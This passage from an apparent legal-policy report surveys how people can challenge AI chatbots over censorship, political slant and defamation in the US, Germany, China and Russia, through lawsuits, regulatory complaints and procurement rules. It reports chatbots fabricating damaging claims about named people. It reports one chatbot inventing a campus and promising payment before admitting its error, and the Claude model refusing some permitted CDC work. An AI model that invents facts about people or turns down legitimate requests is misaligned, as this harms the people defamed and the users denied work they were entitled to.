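The claimant must also identify a legal wrong, which a complaint about censorship will usually fail to do. No general rule requires a private company to answer a question, or to answer it fully. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restrains the US government, not companies, so a claimant cannot invoke it against Google or DeepSeek. The claim has to be based on some other duty, such as one created by a contract or a specific promise in an advertisement.

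A false statement about someone is different, because defamation law protects that person's reputation. The person can sue without ever having used the model.

| What the model did | Possible legal wrong | Who could sue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused to discuss the 1989 crackdown | Breach of a contract or a specific promise | A customer who relied on the promise |
| Called Taiwan part of China | Usually none | Usually nobody |
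| Falsely called a living dissident a terrorist | Defamation | The dissident |
| Left out that a dissident's conviction was for peaceful speech | Defamation, if the answer implies a false fact | The dissident |

Finally, the court needs power over the defendant and a remedy it can order. An American court can award money but would hesitate to dictate what a model writes about Taiwan.

### The New York case against Baidu

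The closest American precedent on censorship for a foreign state is a 2011 lawsuit against Baidu, the company behind China's largest search engine. The plaintiffs were New York writers and video producers whose work on the Chinese democracy movement appeared on Google and Bing but not on Baidu, even for users in the United States. They alleged that Baidu blocked it at the Chinese government's behest, and they sought $16 million under civil rights laws, including New York's ban on discrimination by businesses that serve the public.

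Furman (2014), in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, dismissed the case. The judge assumed that Baidu had done everything the plaintiffs alleged and concluded that they would lose anyway. The reasoning had six steps:

1. The government may not override an editor's choices on public issues. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised.
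2. This protection extends to people who select other people's material. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want, although they had not made the floats and had no single message of their own.
3. A search engine also selects and ranks material, using algorithms in which engineers have built their judgements about what users want. Furman saw a strong argument that the First Amendment protects most search results, but did not need to decide that.
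4. The plaintiffs' own case was that Baidu deliberately disfavoured writing about democracy. This made its results an editorial choice on a political subject, whatever the position of other search engines.
5. Baidu did not fit the weaker protection that the Court gave cable television companies in *Turner* (1994). Those companies mostly passed on other people's programmes, could shut broadcasters out of homes, and faced a rule that did not depend on content. Baidu's users could switch to Google with a click, and the plaintiffs wanted to penalise Baidu for what it left out.
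6. A private lawsuit raises the same problem as a law, because a court would impose the penalty.

Baidu's alleged cooperation with Beijing made no difference to Furman, who thought a company has the right to choose its content whether it acts for itself or for China.

This is awkward for a claimant, because stronger evidence of deliberate censorship also makes the results look more like a protected editorial choice. The reasoning fits a chatbot's political filter closely, because someone at the company chose which subjects to block. It fits less well when a model picked up a slant from its training data that nobody chose, but then the claimant has no deliberate act to complain about.

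In a footnote, Furman left open whether a search engine could be liable for false statements about its own methods or results. He cited a Connecticut case in which the state could sue a credit rating agency over such statements even if the First Amendment protected the ratings themselves. But he also cited a federal ruling that dismissed fraud and deceptive practices claims against Google on First Amendment grounds. A claim that a company falsely advertised its chatbot as uncensored, which resembles the FTC's deception theory, is therefore more likely to succeed than a claim over the censorship itself, but it could still fail.

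### The California case against WeChat

The second precedent shows how a company can keep such a dispute out of court. In January 2021, Citizen Power Initiatives for China, a non-profit that promotes democracy in China, and six anonymous Californian users of WeChat sued the app's owner, Tencent. The non-profit alleged that Tencent gave Californian users' data to the Chinese government and required Chinese citizens in California to obey Chinese law on the app. The eleven claims included violations of privacy, free speech and equal protection.

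Tencent asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure required by its 2018 terms of service. The users had joined before 2018, and nobody disputed that they had never agreed to those terms. In May 2024 an appeal court held them to the arbitration clause anyway. Kilpatrick Townsend's *California appellate court finds WeChat users are bound by arbitration agreement* explains that the users had based their case on other parts of the same terms, so the court would not let them reject the arbitration clause.

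The appeal court left the trial judge to decide whether the clause was too unfair to enforce and whether it could cover a request for an order protecting the public. A year later, the judge ruled for Tencent. *Tencent can take WeChat privacy claims to arbitration, California judge says* (MLex, 2025) describes the arbitration as non-public. *Tencent gets California privacy claims against WeChat sent to arbitration* (Swift, 2025) adds that the claims must be arbitrated individually, so the users lost the chance to represent all Californians who use WeChat.

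More than four years after the filing, the plaintiffs had no ruling on whether Tencent's conduct was lawful. An arbitrator might still rule in their favour, but a private decision sets no precedent and other users may never learn of it.

Anyone who has not accepted a chatbot's terms, such as an advocacy group, is better off basing a claim on the company's advertising or on defamation, because a claim based on a promise in the terms may have to go to arbitration. Most users accept the terms when they sign up, so it is worth checking for a deadline to opt out of arbitration. OpenAI, for example, has given new American users 30 days.

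### American suits over false statements

People have done somewhat better when an AI made false claims about them:

| Case | False claim | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host faced an embezzlement lawsuit | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settlement in August 2025, with an advisory role for the activist |
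| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | The judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The state had sued a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | A campaign group relied on federal money | Injunction in September 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription scams | Injunction in May 2026, which Google plans to appeal |

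American internet companies usually defend such cases with Section 230, a law that shields them from liability for content their users provide. In December 2025, a federal magistrate judge dismissed a suit over content moderation at TikTok and YouTube partly on this ground, according to TikTok's lawyers, King & Spalding (2025). Law professors Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?* why Section 230 does not protect text that a company's own AI generates.

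Fault is the harder requirement. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person usually has to show only negligence.

Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams (2026) summarises the court's reasons in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the rest of the context. Walters also could not prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular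 answer was probably false.

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, got further by settling. He sued Meta in April 2025 and settled in August. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta hired him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot. No other American result comes as close to addressing political slant in general. But the settlement was a private deal, and Meta is not known to have changed any particular answer because of it. An adviser with strong political views could also replace one slant with another.

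Starbuck then sued Google in October 2025 for at least $15 million. A Google spokesperson told Insurance Journal that most of the claims concerned errors in an older model, which the company had worked to fix in 2023. The spokesperson also said that a creative user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading (*Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements*).

The complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, and Google did not argue that any of them was true. In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware's standard at this stage is low, and a claim survives if the claimant could conceivably win. Starbuck had sent Google's legal department two written notices before the statements appeared. If the notices covered the same falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, that could be evidence of actual malice.

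Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the AI's statements about itself. Its answers to Starbuck had apparently included claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it. Adams replied that the court could not resolve this before seeing evidence.

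That does not establish that the AI was right, because models often misdescribe their own workings. Adams also left the new legal questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026). Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

The ruling is still useful to someone who suspects state influence, because the case now moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents and question witnesses. Starbuck can try to find out whether anyone at Google designed the alleged bias. The Oversight Board got no such evidence from its freedom of information requests to governments. If a chatbot echoed a foreign government by falsely calling someone a terrorist, that person could also use discovery to seek the developer's instructions to its trainers. It would help if they had already sent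 the company a dated letter quoting each false statement and explaining the error.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, may have the strongest American case. Google's AI-written search summaries allegedly said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, though no such suit existed. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they canceled because of the search results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the company appears not to be a public figure, so it should not have to prove actual malice. The company can also cite specific losses, including a $150,000 contract, and puts its total 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, so the case returned to state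 court in January 2026. There appears to have been no ruling on the main claim since then.

As of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

### Why German claimants have done better

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. It said that Campact, a campaign group, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. Seven weeks later, the Hamburg regional court issued an injunction forbidding xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

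Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company offered no evidence. The court did not accept AI authorship as a defence. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight, and xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on Grok's account. The order protects only Campact, although Grok's reply contained similar claims about four other organisations. It is unclear whether xAI has challenged the order.

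The Munich case concerned the same kind of search summary as Wolf River's. In January 2026 Google showed users AI-generated text that described two related publishers as known for dubious business practices and linked them to companies they had no connection with. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, by letter and then through its online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later. By then a new search had produced much the same text.

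On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of the claims. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had organised the material in its own words and added connections that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users could check the links. The judges answered that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that few people would find the feature useful if they had to check every link.

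Google had stopped showing the contested text before the ruling, but the court still issued the injunction because Google had not given a binding promise and its algorithm might produce the text again. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany. Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) reports that a Frankfurt court had also declined to rule out liability in principle for these summaries.

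The different results come mostly from the law and not from the AI:

| Question | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the claimant prove fault? | Not for an order to stop | Yes, and actual malice if the claimant is a public figure |
| Who must prove whether a damaging claim is true? | The company | Usually the claimant |
| Do warnings or source links protect the company? | Links did not help Google in Munich | Warnings helped OpenAI win in Georgia |
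| What can the claimant usually get? | A quick order not to repeat the statement | Damages, often after years |

German claimants also run a smaller financial risk. The Hamburg court valued the dispute at €10,000, which kept the fees low, and made xAI pay them.

These injunctions could help a dissident living in Germany whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal, but they would do little about omissions. The Munich court rejected one of the publishers' requests because the wording they objected to did not appear in the summary and was at most an opinion that readers might form for themselves. A court can forbid an implied claim only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. An answer that lists a dissident's convictions but leaves out that they were for peaceful speech might meet this test, but a generally hostile tone would not.

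An injunction also bars the developer from letting its AI say certain things, but the developer chooses how to comply. As with a data protection complaint, the developer could block the dissident's name.

### Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers

The Munich court also accepted that Google has a right to freedom of expression under the German constitution, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. American courts have not settled the question.

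The closest Supreme Court ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the answer might differ if a company left the decisions to an AI tool, because a human might not have chosen what to remove.

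Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms whose foreign owners make such decisions abroad. In 2020 the Court had held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Both opinions came after Furman's 2014 ruling on Baidu, so a court might now treat a Chinese developer less generously than he did.

In May 2025, in the first ruling on chatbots, a federal judge in Florida let most claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports that the judge declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that the judge also allowed the family to treat the app as a product, which makes claims over defective design possible.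 Such claims would be hard to apply to a political slant, which rarely injures anyone physically.

The argument for protecting AI output as speech is that people build and use these systems to express ideas. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the American free speech group FIRE, compares engineers and users to writers and directors. It warns that without protection officials could dictate answers, and cites the Missouri attorney general's letter about Trump's ranking as an example of the pressure they already apply. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that without such protection a government could, for instance, allow chatbots to recognise only two genders.

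On the other side, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, argues that a chatbot's output is statistical correlation and does not communicate anyone's thoughts. In his view, a developer sets some rough limits and the system then runs on its own. The law professor Mary Anne Franks argues more narrowly that the Constitution does not protect all speech, so calling the output speech would not settle every case.

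Bergman's argument is stronger when a model absorbed its slant by accident than when the developer chose a message by using a filter or training the model on approved answers.

The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The case involved a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese government magazine. By the same reasoning, Americans probably have a right to use a chatbot that repeats Beijing's positions, and a law banning such chatbots for their views would face a serious challenge.

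This right applies against the government and does not oblige a company to provide the missing facts. It is hard to use even against the government. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued over claims that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court found that they lacked standing and rejected the idea that anyone who wants to hear censored speech can sue. An American who suspects that Washington has pressed a developer to change its model would have to link a particular official's pressure to a particular harm and show that the harm was likely to happen again.

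xAI tried to get a ruling on whether the First Amendment protects the way a company builds a model. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block the Colorado law that the FTC's proposal also targets, which required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act" and cited *Moody*. It argued that the state was forcing it to change Grok's training data and system prompts to fit official views on fairness and race. It also claimed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), that the law burdened users' speech.

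In Colorado's favor, states have long regulated discrimination by businesses. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) explains that the law left enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its complaint relies on equal protection, not free speech, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

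*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July. The case is therefore unlikely to settle the free speech question. Another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, has not settled it either. In September, a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

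Strong free speech protection for AI output would both help and hurt a user who objects to state influence. It would make it harder for American officials to impose an official line on a model, but it would also help a developer that adopts such a line to defeat a user's lawsuit. Users could still sue for defamation or false advertising in some cases, because courts already apply those laws to newspapers and other protected speakers.

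### Bringing a foreign developer to court

A good claim is of little use if the user has no practical way to sue the developer. The terms DeepSeek published in early 2025 said that disputes would be governed by the law of mainland China and heard by the courts for the area where its Hangzhou company is registered. American courts usually enforce such clauses, so an American user might have to sue in China. The terms may have changed since, so a claimant would need to check the version that applied on the day the model gave the disputed answer.

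Consumers in the EU have better protection. They can normally sue in their own country if a company directs its service there, and a choice of foreign law cannot remove the basic protections of their own country's law. The Italian terms that DeepSeek promised the competition authority would help an Italian user show that the company directs its service at Italy.

Someone suing for defamation who never accepted the terms can ignore them, but still has to show that the court has jurisdiction. The Hamburg court relied on Grok having replied in German to a German post about a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* points out that the court did not rely on Grok's mere availability in Germany. A claimant should therefore save the local-language answer and evidence that local people saw it.

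The claimant must then deliver the court papers. China belongs to an international convention on serving documents abroad, but it objects to service by post and requires foreign claimants to go through its authorities. That can take many months, and the authorities can refuse if they think service would harm China's sovereignty or security. They did so in the Baidu case. Stempel (2014) reports that Judge Furman dismissed the lawsuit on procedural grounds in 2013 and later let it resume. It resumed because he allowed the plaintiffs to serve Baidu through a representative in the United States. They never managed to serve the Chinese government, which they had also sued.

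Even a claimant who wins may be unable to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have recognised some foreign awards of money, but they can refuse any judgment that conflicts with China's public interest. They would almost certainly refuse an order to let a model discuss the Tiananmen killings for that reason. Fines like those in the Hamburg order work best against a company with offices or bank accounts in Europe, and DeepSeek has no office there.

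Suing the state behind the censorship is even harder. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, Americans can sue a foreign government only in certain situations, such as disputes over its commercial activities. Censorship is an exercise of government power, and the Act's exception for personal injuries does not cover defamation or misrepresentation. A private company like DeepSeek does not get this immunity just by following Chinese law, but a company might have it if the state directly owns most of its shares.

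It is often easier to sue a local company that uses a model than the model's foreign developer. If a German travel site's assistant runs on Qwen and falsely calls a campaigner a criminal, the campaigner can sue the site in Germany without serving anyone in China. The German courts held xAI and Google responsible partly because the companies had presented the AI's text to the public as their own. That reasoning should also cover a site that only uses another company's model, although the Munich court stressed Google's influence over its algorithms.

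## Complaining inside the state whose values the model carries

The German courts that ruled against xAI and Google had no stake in the false statements. But when a user in China complains about an answer on Tiananmen, the authority that receives the complaint also enforces the rule behind the answer. Complaints in Russia and the United States raise a similar problem, though the legal force behind the contested values differs greatly.

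### What users in China can report

On paper, users in China have complaint rights that American users lack. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require every provider of a public AI service to run an easy-to-use complaints portal, publish its complaint procedure and time limits, handle complaints promptly and tell users the outcome. Under Article 18, users can also report a service to the authorities if it breaks the law or the Measures.

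A user can only make use of these rights by pointing to a rule that the service broke, and the rules on political content all favour saying less:

| What the user reports | What the Measures provide |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot gave a full account of the 1989 killings | If this counts as illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for example by retraining) and tell the authorities |
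| A chatbot refused to discuss the killings | The provider must handle the complaint and reply, but no article requires an answer |
| A chatbot invented a fact about a harmless subject | The provider must take "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| A foreign chatbot broke the content rules | The internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it |

A full account of the killings would almost certainly break the content rules, so a complaint about one could lead to a stricter filter or a retrained model for everyone. A complaint that the model refused to give such an account has no comparable legal basis.

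The Measures call for accurate output and for training data that is true, objective and diverse. A user could cite those provisions in a complaint about a false answer on Tiananmen. But the accuracy rule is in the same article as the political bans, and a provider could not correct the answer without breaking those bans.

Some complaints about refusals might still succeed, because a user could cite the national standard's limit on refusing permitted questions. But the provider would probably respond by having the model give the official answer, so the user would get reframing instead of a refusal.

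Complaining may also be risky. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activities, it must keep the records, inform the authorities and act against the user, for instance by limiting or suspending the account. Repeated tests make a complaint more convincing elsewhere, but a user who submits them here would be giving the provider a list of forbidden questions under their own name. The Measures do not say that asking such a question is illegal, but they do not protect people who complain.

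Users outside China have even less recourse. The Measures cover only services offered in mainland China, so a German who objects to DeepSeek's answers has no clear right to report them under Article 18.

The authorities could find out why a model refuses a question, because Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request. Users in other countries struggle to get this evidence. But inspectors must keep business and state secrets confidential, and the Measures give users no right to see what inspectors find.

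### What Chinese courts have decided

Suing over a wrong answer has not worked much better. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and its answers repeatedly described a campus that did not exist. According to City News Service, the chatbot's replies included a promise to pay Liang 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advice to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the mistake only after he produced official admissions documents.

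Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal status of its own, so its promise could not bind anyone. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, and their approach is "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". A provider therefore faces much more legal risk from an answer that breaks the content rules than from an ordinary mistake. The fault test would also make a lawsuit over censorship very hard to win, because a provider could hardly be at fault for a refusal that the law requires.

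AI companies do lose cases in China when they damage another business. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a February 2024 ruling by the Guangzhou Internet Court against a platform that generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. China Daily reported that a Hangzhou court ordered the providers of an AI writing tool to pay a social media company 100,000 yuan. Such tools can mass-produce fake customer reviews.

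The winners in those cases had a commercial interest that the law protects. None of the three rulings concerned political censorship, and no Chinese court appears to have ruled in favour of a user who challenged it.

### Russian officials and Yandex's Alice

In Russia, the best-documented complaints about chatbots came from senior officials, who objected that the chatbots said too little. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, criticised Alice (Alisa in Russian), an assistant made by the technology company Yandex, and Marusia, an assistant made by the social network VKontakte. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that both refused to discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two Ukrainian regions that Russia claims, or the killing of civilians in Bucha in 2022.

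Fadeyev had expected "hard propaganda" from ChatGPT on the same questions, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) quotes him as saying "it gives the opinion of one side and then the other". He seems to have been complaining about the silence more than asking for a particular answer.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, was more threatening. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* reports that Yandex's chatbot, Alice, would not tell him when the United States had passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets. It also avoided his question about alleged monuments to Nazis in Ukraine. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Medvedev called Alice a coward and suggested that its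 reluctance to answer questions badly damaged trust in Yandex's products.

Yandex had reasons to restrict Alice's answers. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army, so an accurate answer about Bucha could have been dangerous for the company. Alice had also caused embarrassment by expressing support for Stalin and for violence two weeks after its launch, according to *Russian Voice Assistant Alice Goes Rogue* (2017). When Thomas Kent, a professor at Columbia University, asked whether Russia was a democracy, Alice replied, "I don't understand this topic" (Straight Arrow News' *'Alice,' Russia's AI, says 'better keep quiet' on Putin, political questions*).

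Alice has also given very different answers. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, recounts asking it in Russian who had started the war. It blamed Ukraine, backed by the West, and called the Bucha massacre staged. These answers are much closer to what Medvedev might have wanted.

There is no evidence that the officials' complaints changed the answers. The testers asked different questions, and Yandex may have changed the model behind Alice for other reasons. It is also unclear how Yandex and VKontakte responded to the complaints. But the case shows the risk of complaining only about a refusal, since the answer that replaces it may be worse.

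### The American rules on "woke AI"

The United States has no law that requires chatbots to follow an official line, but it does have rules about which models the government may buy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

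The first requirement is truth-seeking, which means a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality. Models must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

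In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the unbiased AI principles. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave them until 11 March 2026 to create a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Vendors must also give users a way to send feedback, though a general inbox is enough. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

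A federal employee who gets a slanted answer can therefore complain to their agency, which is the vendor's customer. If the agency agrees and the vendor refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract. Under the order, the vendor must then pay for removing the model, provided it had a reasonable period to fix the problem. But the employee cannot force the agency to act, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

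The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out a contract clause under which users report biased, harmful or false answers to the contractor. The contractor must sort and address the reports and summarise them for the department on request. If the department finds a serious breach, it sets a deadline for correcting it. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance reviews or end the contract. The clause does not cover the organisations that run the department's national laboratories, because the department is still working out how to apply the rules to research.

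Agencies can also ask vendors about foreign influence. The budget office's list of optional questions covers any training outside the United States and any change made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". An agency buying a product based on Qwen could ask what Alibaba had changed to satisfy Chinese regulators. Few other buyers have such a useful question in their official guidance. But agencies do not have to apply the rules to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, which is how many Chinese models are available. They need only check these models before use.

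### Neutrality or the government's own view

Supporters can point out that the order covers only what the government buys. It says Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and a company that dislikes the terms can still sell to everyone else. A company can also satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The budget office's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", and the Energy Department's clause bars contractors from favouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Under the department's wording, an employee could as easily report a model for flattering Trump as for criticising him.

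The order is much less even-handed. DEI is the only ideology it names, and it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI's concepts. Scholars study both, and an accurate answer about discrimination in mortgage lending might have to mention them. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". An analysis in Lawfare objects, much as critics of the FTC's proposal do, that every AI system has some bias. The optional question about other governments' rules also leaves out the US government, whose influence an American critic might worry about most.

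The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has drafted and revised an AI clause that addresses these problems. The first draft, in March 2026, treated DEI as an ideological dogma that a model must not favour, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). A June draft would let the agency test models for bias without telling vendors its methods in advance. Jenner & Block notes that the agency would have to reveal them only if it used the results against a vendor. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir among the companies that objected to the draft.

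The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias. If the agency ends a contract over a breach, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order.

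But the government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The softer wording therefore leaves the government at least as much discretion as before.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a 20 October memo describes compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory and provides contract templates that the Pentagon's branches can adapt.

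The disclosure rules are the easiest part to defend, because they expose political instructions no matter who wrote them. The government's power to judge bias is harder to defend while the government is also a political actor and a large customer. Vendors that sell one model to everyone may find it easier to adjust it for all users than to maintain a separate federal version. The government would then shape the answers given to people who never dealt with it. It would be a good sign of neutrality if an agency acted on a report that a model was biased in the administration's favour.

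### What has happened so far

No agency appears to have done that. There also seems to be no public case of a federal employee's report changing a model's answers, or of an agency ending a contract over the two principles. Agencies do not have to publish reports or outcomes, so some may have acted privately. The GSA and Pentagon contract terms are also less than two months old.

The closest example predates the reporting process. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from CDC staff. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The CDC got Anthropic to loosen the model's refusals without threatening to end the contract,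 though the refusals do not seem to have been political and the fix was for one customer.

The court mentioned the CDC in a much larger dispute between Anthropic and the government. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the defence secretary barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, not about biased answers, and the government did not rely on the neutrality rules.

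The case tested whether a court would overrule the government's treatment of an AI supplier. In March the California court paused the ban, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing systems. In August the court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI vendor.

A month later, in separate proceedings, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. A supplier can therefore fight the government in court, but may lose.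 An employee whose report an agency ignores would have far fewer grounds to sue.

### How the three compare

| | China | Russia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may complain | Users of public AI services on the mainland | The documented complaints came from senior officials | Federal employees who use a model at work |
| Who judges | The provider, then the authorities that enforce the content rules | The company, under pressure from officials | The agency that bought the model |
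| Whether courts can overrule the government | Very unlikely on political content | Very unlikely on the war, since courts enforce the wartime speech laws | Yes, although they have split over Anthropic |
| Whether results are published | The provider must tell the complainant, but need not tell the public | No published decision on these complaints is known | Agencies have no duty to publish them |

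All three governments have an interest in what the models say, but they apply very different amounts of pressure. A Chinese provider that refuses to correct forbidden content can lose the right to offer its service, and its managers may face criminal charges. A Russian company has to consider that statements about the war can lead to prison sentences. An American developer that fails the neutrality rules loses the government as a customer, although the campaign against Anthropic shows that the government may try to do more.

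The consequences of complaining also differ between countries. An American can publish a list of a chatbot's political refusals, report them to the press and switch to a competitor. Someone in China who publicized a chatbot's refusals to answer questions about Tiananmen could lose their account and attract police attention. For that person, privately using a different model may be safer than any complaint, though accessing foreign services also carries risks.

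Outsiders may be able to find out whether the American reporting process has any effect. The Oversight Board's freedom of information requests did not cover US agencies, but a journalist or advocacy group could ask the Energy Department for any summaries of user reports it has collected from contractors and any notices of non-compliance. The department could withhold trade secrets. It may never have asked contractors for a summary, but learning that would also show how seriously it takes the reports.
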